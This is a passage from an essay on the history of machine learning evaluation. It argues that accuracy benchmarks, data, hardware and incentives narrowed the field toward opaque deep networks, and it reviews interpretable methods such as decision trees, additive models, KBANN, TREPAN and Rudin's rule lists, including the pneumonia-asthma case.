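Wayne's first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's system relied on hand-written rules. BBN, a technology company, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states. Each state has some probability of producing a given sound and of leading to a given next state. Engineers estimate these probabilities from recordings, and the system uses them to pick the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's system.

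Koch and Peterson report that BBN's model won narrowly. The organisers invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one decisively.

The narrow first win was weak evidence by itself. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes test sets of only 100 sentences, or about 830 words. If a system gets 90% of those words right, chance alone can easily move its score by a percentage point in either direction. The rules also allowed a system to be tested either on speakers whose voices it had trained on or on new speakers. BBN's system was tested on speakers it had trained on, which is easier, so the systems being compared may not have faced equally hard tests.

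The test set was not fully hidden either. The organisers drew it from a list of 2,200 sentences that BBN had written, and both teams had the whole list. Pallett notes that some of the grammars had been adapted to that list, including the test sentences.

Still, the two contests gave both sides a result after years of unproductive argument. They also set a precedent by giving the losing system no credit for having rules that a linguist could read and object to individually.

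### What the single score displaced

Koch and Peterson contrast this "formal" evaluation with the "organic" kind found in most sciences, where reviewers and readers gradually weigh accuracy against simplicity, explanation and theoretical interest. They argue that AI researchers came to treat accuracy as the only value that mattered. Their evidence includes 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives.

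The shift to judging methods by benchmark accuracy took decades. Pat Langley, the first editor of machine learning's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning, good methods needed little data and computation, and Vladimir Vapnik's later theory linked good predictions to simplicity.

Many papers also printed learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 85% with 100 examples and 88% with 10,000, while another reaches 60% and 90%. A table of final accuracies shows only the second method's two-point lead, and omits the first method's large advantage when data are scarce, which a learning curve would show. Koch and Peterson write that such tables have largely replaced learning curves, so researchers have less reason to develop methods that need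 little data.

### Two models one point apart

The same thing can happen to readability. Suppose two teams compete to predict which hospital patients need urgent care. One trains a large neural network and the other a short decision tree. The organisers measure each model's accuracy, then test its readability by giving people the model and some patients' records and counting how often they can predict its answer.

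| Model | Accuracy | People's predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91% | 55% |
| Decision tree | 90% | 95% |

If the organisers rank on accuracy alone, the network wins. If they use both columns, neither model is better at everything, and someone has to decide what readability is worth. Let the combined score be accuracy plus w times readability. The tree then wins when

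90 + 95w > 91 + 55w,

or when w is more than 1/40. Anyone willing to give up one point of accuracy for 40 points of readability should therefore choose the tree. Choosing the network can also be reasonable, since it gets 100 more patients right in every 10,000.

Suppose researchers then work only on the network because it won, and it gains a point of accuracy a year for five years. The gap grows to six points, and the tree wins only if w exceeds 0.15. Readability now seems to require giving up six times as much accuracy as before, although nobody has tried to improve the tree. Ranking methods on one score can therefore turn a small early difference into a large one.

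### AlexNet's win and the years after it

The gap in the 2012 ImageNet contest was much larger. Entrants trained their systems on more than a million labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and each system could make five guesses per test image. AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, failed to include the right label in its guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson describe AlexNet's design as nearly identical to a network LeCun had built in 1989. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, while LeCun's network had 10,000, and graphics processors had made training on that scale practical.

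An 11-point lead in accuracy would outweigh a good deal of readability, and the runner-up wasn't very readable anyway. It turned each image into a long list of hand-designed measurements of edges and textures, then passed the list to a trained classifier. Engineers understood each measurement, but nobody could follow a decision the way a reader follows a short decision tree. So the contest didn't make researchers give up a transparent image recogniser.

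Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues for keywords linked to five approaches. They then estimated how fast researchers published papers on each. The number of deep learning papers multiplied from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field shrank.

Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture and blame it partly on incentives. When a researcher's career depends on reporting the highest accuracy yet, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method.

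The 2024 version of their paper presents benchmarking mainly as creating the conditions for deep learning. A newer version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" in which each strengthened the other. Ranking by accuracy favoured deep learning, and the opacity of deep networks made it harder to judge research in any other way. A reviewer can check a proof or read a small model, but can check little about a network with 60 million parameters except its score. The 2024 version had made a similar point, though mostly as a warning to other sciences. If the newer account is right, opacity was partly a cause of the reliance on benchmarks as well as a result of it.

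### Why interpretability had no score

Reporting interpretability alongside accuracy requires a measure of it that people accept. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that interpretability differs in kind from what benchmarks usually measure. Unlike whether a photograph contains a bird, whether a system is interpretable depends on standards that people have to work out together, and researchers have not settled what those standards should be.

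Cost is another obstacle. Once people have labelled a test set, a computer can score any number of models on it for almost nothing, but the test in the hospital example needs new volunteers for every model.

Automatic measures take less effort but can mislead. Descriptions for partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as those for fully trained ones, and Drori's pruning method produced a neat circuit even for a nonsense task. If conferences had ranked interpretability research by scores like these, researchers might have spent years improving descriptions that didn't correspond to anything real.

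The distinction Lotfi and colleagues draw is less sharp than it looks, however, because anyone can check whether a prediction about a model's answers came true, even if people may disagree about whether making such predictions is what interpretability means. A benchmark could count correct predictions about untried inputs, like the one Gao and colleagues made about long lists. It would still cover only one meaning of interpretability, and people might predict ordinary cases well while missing a rare, dangerous one. Several narrow scores seem feasible, but researchers seem unlikely to agree on a single one.

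### Objections before and after 2012

Researchers complained about benchmarks long before AlexNet. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) quotes Lorenza Saitta's 1995 complaint that benchmarks let researchers publish "dull papers" about small variations on existing algorithms. Langley later objected to "bake-offs", by which he meant mindless comparisons that reveal little about why an algorithm works.

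A few months before AlexNet's win, *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the previous year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 with experiments, 34 used only artificial data or datasets from one popular public archive, and only one explained what its results meant for the field the data came from. Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

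Wagstaff cared mainly about practical benefit and wanted researchers to measure things like money and lives saved. An opaque system can do well on those measures. But she also noted that reviewers didn't ask which kinds of error were common, which matters directly for control. Two mushroom classifiers can be equally accurate even if one mostly errs by rejecting edible mushrooms and the other by accepting poisonous ones.

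After 2012, critics worried more about understanding. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed understanding through rigorous experiments as one legitimate aim of a paper, alongside theory and building an accurate system. They criticized papers that failed to identify where an improvement came from. If a team adds a new component and also tunes its training more carefully, it has to test the changes separately to find out which one raised the score.

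### The alchemy dispute

The best-known protest came from Ali Rahimi in December 2017. He and Ben Recht had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) explains that he meant researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly. He recalled that in 2007 a "rigor police" at the conference had kept him and Recht honest about their mathematics.

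Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that Rahimi and colleagues later proposed remedies, such as removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but AI had become too important to society for such slapdash methods.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable but argued that it usually comes after the invention. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. He attributed this to theorists rarely studying anything complicated until it matters in practice.

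LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He believed it had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, even though they worked well, because nobody could prove that training would converge. He compared choosing a worse method because it has a theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when they are somewhere else.

The two men were arguing about why training works, not about what a trained model has learned. Support vector machines, the main rivals of neural networks around 2000, came with mathematical guarantees, but a large one can be as hard to interpret as a neural network. A complete theory of training might therefore leave a network's decisions unexplained. Rahimi's proposed tests are more relevant to interpretability, since removing a part and seeing what fails can also show what that part does.

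### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and encourage gaming. He still thinks they drove real progress, which puzzles him because by the textbook they shouldn't have worked. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, because repeated testing lets them fit their models to its quirks. Instead, they put test sets on the internet and used them for years, and more than 15,000 papers report results on one of them, CIFAR-10.

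His explanation is that a model's accuracy can change a lot from one dataset to another, but the ranking of models carries over. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 generally do better on ImageNet, and the best on ImageNet tend to be the best on other datasets. In a stricter test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

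This is good evidence that researchers didn't choose deep networks because of some peculiarity of ImageNet, but it concerns only accuracy. A reliable accuracy ranking doesn't show which models people can understand, and it may have made that question easier to ignore.

Hardt thinks benchmarks have become a less reliable way to compare models. Developers train language models on much of the internet, so one model may beat another because it was trained on more material like the test. He suggests training each model on the same task data before comparing them. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones, a problem similar to one in voting. Models can grade each other, but when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction for the judge's bias at most halves the number of human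 labels needed.

### Weighing the causal claim

Koch and Peterson make a plausible case that benchmarking narrowed the field, but their evidence can't isolate its effect. Their interviews rely partly on memory, and their counts of papers show what researchers published, not why. They also acknowledge that large datasets, faster hardware and corporate money all arrived at about the same time.

Before 2012, researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years without settling on one approach, which also counts against a simple version of the claim that benchmarks decided which methods survived. According to Koch and Peterson, readable methods such as decision trees and Bayesian networks were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, and several families of method remained competitive for years afterwards. Benchmarking produced a monoculture only once one method had pulled far ahead.

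Accuracy rankings didn't always favour opaque methods. Lotfi and colleagues say that researchers turned away from neural networks around 2000 because support vector machines looked stronger on benchmarks. This conflicts with LeCun's account, in which researchers abandoned neural networks because of theorists' preferences, despite the networks' good results. Lotfi and colleagues also point to machine translation, where researchers tried neural networks in 1997 but older statistical systems led the benchmarks until well into the 2010s. Accuracy benchmarks don't measure how easy a model is to understand, so they favour a transparent model only when it is the most accurate.

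Benchmarks have also exposed failures that readable designs did not prevent. The expert systems of the 1980s consisted of rules that anyone could inspect, yet Koch and Peterson mention one that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system. It had no rule to exclude this. Testing it on enough real patients would have had a fair chance of revealing the gap before doctors used it.

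Benchmarks probably had less effect on which method won in 2012 than on how much researchers worked on the losing methods afterwards. Even without benchmarks, companies would have wanted the most accurate speech and image recognisers, and AlexNet's lead would have been hard to ignore.

### Proposals for broader evaluation

*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) lists earlier proposals to report energy use, model size and fairness beside the main score, and to give separate results for different groups of people. Progress has been limited. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks highlighted today are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. It argues that these benchmarks serve marketing more than scientific measurement.

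*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a way to choose w. Most benchmarks fix the weight of each measure in advance, but the paper proposes weights that reflect what the people affected by a system value and that can change over time. A hospital and a photo-sharing company could then rank the same two models differently. The proposal is theoretical, and it still requires a way to measure readability.

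Lotfi and colleagues propose that reviewers score conference submissions under several systems at once, perhaps one that rewards new ideas and another that rewards benchmark results, and that the conference accept the best papers from each. A readable model that came second on accuracy could then be published without first having to match rivals that had benefited from years of work. When papers were nearly equal, the organisers would sometimes choose at random, to reduce the effect of any bias shared by many reviewers.

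They answer several objections. One is that the harm is impossible to prove because nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. They concede this but compare it to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will matter. Another objection is that protected research may be bad. They accept that some of it will fail, and would give it limited time and then evaluate the results.

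The scheme is untested, although part of it already exists. Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* judge papers on correctness and significance and don't require a better benchmark score. Comparing the later influence of its papers with that of conference papers could help show whether looser rules help useful methods survive, though the journal and the conferences attract different submissions.

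## Transparent models and rule extraction, and why they lost ground

Anyone who wanted a readable model in 2012 could choose from several tested kinds. Statisticians and computer scientists had been building them since the early 1980s, and hospitals, banks and insurers used some of them. Other researchers had found ways to put rules into neural networks or extract rules from them.

### Trees, curves and graphs

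The best-known way to learn a decision tree is CART, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. At each step, it tries every variable and threshold and keeps the split that leaves the two groups purest. As Bau explains, CART measures impurity with the Gini value, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of a group that belongs to class k.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients died. The Gini value is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. Splitting the patients at a blood pressure threshold might give a group of 20, of whom 14 died, and a group of 80, of whom 6 died. The average Gini value of the two groups, weighted by size, would then fall to about 0.195. CART makes the best split it finds, then repeats the search inside each group. It never checks whether a worse first split would have led to a better tree.

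A generalized additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1986, gives each variable a curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a baseline. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The original fitting procedure starts with rough curves, then repeatedly adjusts each one to fit the error the others leave. The curve for age shows a reader how the model uses age, whatever the values of the other variables.

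Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, represent variables as points joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, and fever occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, a fever raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. A doctor can check each number and correct one table without changing the rest. But a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, unless the designer assumes a simpler rule for how the causes combine.

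### Putting rules into networks

In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin combined rules with backpropagation. Their method, KBANN, turns each rule into a unit. For the rule "if a and b, then c", unit c gets a weight of 4 from each condition and an offset of −6. Its input is 4 − 6 = −2 when one condition is true, so it stays mostly off, and 8 − 6 = 2 when both are true, so it turns on. KBANN then adds weak connections to the other inputs and trains the whole network on examples, which can correct the rules.

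They tested it on 106 short pieces of DNA, asking whether each contained a promoter, a sequence that marks where a gene starts. They trained each method on all but one example and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every example. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network 8 and a decision tree 19. The gap between 4 and 8 is small, but it fits the expectation that expert knowledge helps when data are scarce.

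Training can blur the original rules, so Towell and Shavlik also developed a way to extract the revised ones. Their method groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average and drops groups that make no difference. The extracted rules often take the form "at least three of these five conditions are true". The method relied on the network having started from rules, and nobody could write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph.

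### Extracting a tree from any network

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed that restriction in the mid-1990s. Their algorithm, TREPAN, needs no access to a network's weights. It puts questions to the network and builds a decision tree that imitates the answers:

1. **Label:** The network classifies all the training examples, and its answers replace the true ones.
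2. **Choose a branch:** TREPAN expands the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of cases that arrive there, and fidelity is how often the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that gets 40% of cases with 90% agreement scores 0.04, so it comes before one that gets 5% of cases with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025.
3. **Query:** If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that branch, TREPAN makes up more that satisfy the conditions leading to it and has the network classify them.
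4. **Split:** It finds the best single test, then tries to improve it by building an "at least m of n" condition around it.
5. **Stop:** A branch ends when the network almost certainly gives all cases there the same answer. The whole tree stops at 15 tests.

Learned trees often have few examples left to guide the choices near the bottom, and the third step solves this problem. However, TREPAN draws each artificial value separately, so some of its artificial examples may combine values that never occur together.

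| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree (C4.5) | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, although for promoters the difference could have been due to chance. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 tests on average and C4.5's had 155.

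They are less convincing as explanations. The promoter tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of test cases. Each answer is either yes or no, so exactly one of the two was right each time, and the accuracy figures imply that it was the network in about three of every five disagreements. When the tree is right and the network is wrong, the tree's answer is useful for finding promoters but wrong as a description of the network. The networks were also small, with no more than 40 hidden units and at most 64 inputs, each of which already had a name.

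### The pneumonia models

The best-known argument for transparent models comes from American hospitals, where a large project in the mid-1990s tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project and apply newer methods to its data.

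AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight, scored 0.77. On another, the networks led by only about 0.02.

A third method learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

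The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned to rate asthma patients as low-risk. The team could have dealt with this, for example by removing the asthma variable and retraining, but they didn't know what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women also got more intensive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk too, without anyone noticing. The team therefore chose intelligible models such as logistic regression for the planned clinical trial, despite their lower scores. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the team could fix it by changing one weight.

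In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on data from 14,199 of the patients, of whom about 11% had died. They also tried adding terms for pairs of variables:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A person can read a pairwise term as a coloured map. The final model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of 46 variables.

| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for return to hospital within 30 days |
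|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small models added together) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the 1990s network at about 0.86, level with the readable additive model with pairs.

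Each term adds to or subtracts from a patient's log odds. Someone with average values for everything has log odds of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. Very low blood pressure can add another 1, which raises it to about 30%. The asthma problem was easy to see in this form because the graph for asthma sloped down. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can delete the term or redraw the graph so asthma raises the risk.

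The graphs also exposed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk as well, probably because those patients also got help sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the old neural network had probably learned such patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system hadn't produced rules about them. A gap in the heart rate curve between 40 and 120 led the researchers to discover that the hospitals had recorded every normal heart rate as zero.

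The patients in the test set had received the same special care as those in the training set, so a repaired model would overestimate how many of the asthmatic patients died. The repaired model would be safer to use, but its AUC would probably fall. A benchmark would then rank the dangerous model first, because an accuracy score does not show whether a model is suited to predicting outcomes under existing care or to deciding treatment. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, describes the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer, which needs the first, and bad for deciding treatment.

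Deleting the asthma term might not remove the whole effect, because other terms, such as wheezing, may partly identify the same patients. The model for returns to hospital has 4,456 terms, which makes it much harder to inspect as a whole. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect a given patient's prediction, which explains one prediction at a time. Still, an expert can correct one term without changing the others, whereas people who edit language models have found such isolated changes hard to make.

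### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, where she argues that deep networks and large collections of trees often do no better than short rule lists or simple weighted sums.

She also objects to the usual test of the trade-off, running several algorithms on one fixed dataset. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by reading a model's results, noticing mistakes in the data and trying again. A readable model makes that cycle easier, so it can end up more accurate.

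Rudin's main example is predicting whether people will be arrested again after their release. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her group found that three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On a form with 130 entries, a clerk who gets 1% of entries wrong would make at least one mistake about 73% of the time.

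An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods such as CART choose one split at a time, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

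COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it first seems, because it is opaque due to secrecy. As Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. More relevantly, she reports that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict new arrests about equally well.

Rudin is equally critical of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user can't tell which. This applies to TREPAN, whose agreement ranged from 86% to 96%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't guarantee a correct explanation, because the simpler model can reach the same answers from different variables. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that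 COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Craven and Shavlik's results seem to contradict Rudin. Their data had meaningful variables too, yet networks beat ordinary decision trees on all four tasks, by 13.5 points for heart disease. But Rudin finds the same fault with C4.5, the algorithm that built those trees, as with CART, so the trees' scores don't show how accurate the best readable model could have been. The pneumonia figures support her. In the 1990s, choosing a readable model could lower AUC by 0.09, but twenty years later the best readable model matched or beat every other model in the comparison. With the methods people had, readability did trade off against accuracy, but some of that trade-off disappeared once researchers worked on better methods.

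### Tables, images, speech and text

Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports this. In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But opaque models have improved too. The same year, Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. If that lead holds, choosing an interpretable model for a small table may again mean giving up some accuracy.

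Images are different because a single pixel means almost nothing. An edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels, and an additive model with one curve per pixel can't represent relations. It couldn't even learn the symmetry task from 1986, in which the right value for the first input depends on the last. Adding terms for three pairs of inputs would solve that task, but a 224-by-224 black-and-white photograph has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising a dog depends on many pixels at once.

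Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. Her group built a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so it can highlight a bird's beak and show the similar beak it matched. In 2019, it was at most a few percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks at identifying bird species. People can see which parts the network matched, but an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as similar, so the model is less transparent than three rules about age and prior offences.

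The big improvement in speech recognition came from replacing one component. Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft reported in 2011 that using a deep network inside a hidden Markov system cut the word error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. The earlier system was only partly readable. Engineers knew which sound each state stood for, but each state relied on a large set of fitted numbers.

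For decades, language modeling had a fairly transparent method, the n-gram model. It predicts the next word from how often that word followed the previous few words in the training text, so a person can trace any prediction to a list of counts. According to Bau, even supporters of decision trees reported that the trees did worse than n-grams. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, most of which will never occur in any training text, and the counts for one phrase can't be used to predict what follows a similar one. Distributed representations solve this problem by letting a network apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas. The readable language models of the last few years, whether weight-sparse or built on named concepts, keep that advantage by starting from a transformer.

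Rudin's argument therefore holds up best where people had already organized the data into meaningful variables before training. Many decisions about parole, credit and medical treatment rely on such data, and the opaque models used for them were often unnecessary. The systems that now worry safety researchers most don't learn from data of this kind.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even when they aren't better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Backpropagation and image networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a network does. Graphics processors, developed for video games, happened to be good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor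 cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

A decision tree applies different tests to patients on different branches, so it makes less efficient use of a chip designed to do the same operation on many numbers at once.

The same forces can work against new kinds of network. Hooker describes a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, which were meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of parts in images better. These networks group units into "capsules", each of which outputs a list of numbers and sends it to the capsules in the next layer that its fellow capsules agree with. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and Google's own AI chips, because their operations didn't fit the standard matrix routines.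 When researchers can run fewer experiments on an idea, they have less chance to improve it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that the dominance of transformers encourages chip makers to optimise for them, which makes rival designs more expensive to try.

Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her history also includes a period when the available software favoured readable methods. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Rule-based systems had better tools for decades but didn't learn to recognise photographs.

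Hardware explains less about why transparent models lost ground than it does about capsules. Small trees and additive models train quickly on an ordinary computer, so a lack of suitable chips hardly held them back. Faster chips also wouldn't have enabled an additive model to recognise a dog by summing a separate curve for each pixel. Graphics processors mainly explain why neural networks improved so fast once people had the data to train them.

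### Learning from more data

Bau writes that as data grew in the late 1990s, the early interpretable methods didn't scale as well as some opaque ones. One reason is that their form limits the answers they can give. A decision tree with 15 yes-or-no tests, for example, has 16 endpoints, so it can give at most 16 different answers. If half the patients at an endpoint die, 100 examples are enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points and 10,000 to within about half a point, and more data after that makes almost no difference.

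A tree can use more data if it is allowed to grow, but then it stops being easy to read. C4.5 used about 18 tests for the 303 heart patients and 155 for the 20,000 DNA examples, although the DNA task also had more variables. The additive model went from 56 terms for pneumonia to 4,456 for hospital readmission. It stayed accurate at that size, finishing 0.0002 behind the best opaque method after training on nearly 200,000 patients. Readable models therefore don't always fall behind in accuracy when there is more data, but in these cases the larger models lost the readability that had made them attractive.

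Money and training also worked against transparent models. Rudin points out that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy. She adds that universities were teaching researchers deep learning rather than interpretable methods, and that a readable model takes more expert time to build. Conferences also selected methods by accuracy, so researchers had little reason to spend that time.

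### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the most influential account of why hand-built methods lose. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first and feels satisfying, but that general methods eventually outperform these systems by making better use of growing computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation.

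The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the winning systems contained plenty of human knowledge. Image networks, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that the value of human-designed structure depends on the supply of data. A Go program can generate as much data as it needs by playing itself, but human-designed structure still helps in the many real problems where data are scarce or conditions change. KBANN's results on 106 pieces of DNA fit Welling's argument.

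Sutton's lesson is also about methods that start from what people already believe, such as KBANN and expert systems, rather than about readable models in general. CORELS and additive models start from data, and the pneumonia model learned from its data that asthma was important. But these models have to be simple enough to read, which will reduce accuracy on tasks that have no simple solution, however the models are trained.

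### Kaplan's statement on algorithms

The claim that scale left researchers no choice assumes that progress came mainly from bigger computers and more data. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped discover how predictably language models improve with size. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives figures on how well successive Claude models predicted text before reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

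Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss on text, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. The later versions became more capable mainly through reinforcement learning, without getting much better at predicting text.

The statement is incomplete evidence. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't said which new algorithms it used or how much each one contributed. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for the strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even 10²⁶ is about 200 million times what AlexNet needed.

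The effects of algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help only slightly in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that runs only part of the network for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone tallying the sources of progress would credit the fourfold gain to the algorithm, even though it also required the larger training run.

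Even so, Kaplan's statement makes it harder to argue that computing power alone explains why transparent models lost ground. If years of work on algorithms brought most of the recent gains, the amount of work a method receives matters a lot, and transparent methods received far less. On tabular data, a modest effort closed most of the gap. The comparison is much less encouraging for images and text, because the algorithms Kaplan credits all improved networks that could already use more data, and nobody has yet found a readable kind of model that can use more data without growing too large to read.

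## Publishing papers, code and weights openly

Researchers could adopt deep networks quickly after 2012 partly because the people who built them shared their work openly. Teams in DARPA's contests had already explained their methods to one another, and by the late 2010s many laboratories also published their code and trained weights. This openness spread methods that nobody could fully explain, which could have made AI systems harder to control, but it also let outsiders examine those systems, which could have helped.

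### Methods, code and weights

A laboratory can publish its method, its code or its trained weights. For the two-weight network, the method is backpropagation, the code is the program that runs it, and the weights after one training step are 0.74 and 3.04.

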